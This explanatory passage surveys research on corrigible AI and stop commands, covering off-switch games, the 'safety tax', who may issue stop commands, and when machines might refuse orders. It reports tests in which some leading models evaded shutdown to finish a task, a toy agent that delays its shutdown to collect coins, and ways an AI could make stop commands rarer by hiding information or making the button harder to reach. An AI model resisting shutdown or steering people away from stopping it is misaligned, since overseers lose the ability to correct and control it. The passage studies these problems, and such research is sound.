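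*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates safety values from the task, and proves that an AI with those values will accept shutdown in a version of the off-switch game with private information. According to *The Oversight Game*, a lexicographic approach like this doesn't need the AI to be uncertain about what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a method that designers could apply to any goal to make an AI shut down on command without preventing or provoking the command.

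Current models don't reliably obey stop commands. In tests that Thorstad reviews, some leading models evaded shutdown to finish a task, although clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated this in most of them.

Some ways of preventing resistance make an AI less useful, a loss that Thorstad calls a safety tax. He examines a method that trains an AI not to care how long it keeps running. In a simple game, an agent can press a button that delays its shutdown and gives it time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but one trained with this method presses it only about half the time, however many coins it could collect. A rule that applies only after someone asks the AI to stop would avoid this particular loss.

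If an AI must always obey a command to stop, it must also obey mistaken ones. Benavoli and colleagues reply that other arrangements should make stopping safe, as when a qualified pilot takes over after an autopilot switches off. Designers still have to decide who can give the command. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a car to manual mode, which the car shouldn't allow.

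Orders in general are harder to make binding than stop commands, because obeying an order can do harm that stopping usually doesn't. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) that machines should sometimes refuse orders, but that people should sometimes reject the refusal, because machines can be wrong too. Milli and colleagues want robots to decide intelligently which orders to follow, but to err towards obedience while the robots' models of people are unreliable.

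An AI could follow a binding rule to stop on command and still make sure that people seldom gave the command. The rule therefore has to cover what the AI does beforehand. It would have to forbid particular methods of preventing stops, such as hiding information or making the stop button harder to reach, because a ban on everything that makes stops less likely would also forbid doing the job well. Designers may not think of all these methods.

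An AI can still work out what a stop command meant after obeying it. If a programmer stops a coding agent by accident, the agent should obey, but it needn't conclude that its plan was bad. The cost of giving the command should affect only what the agent learns from it.
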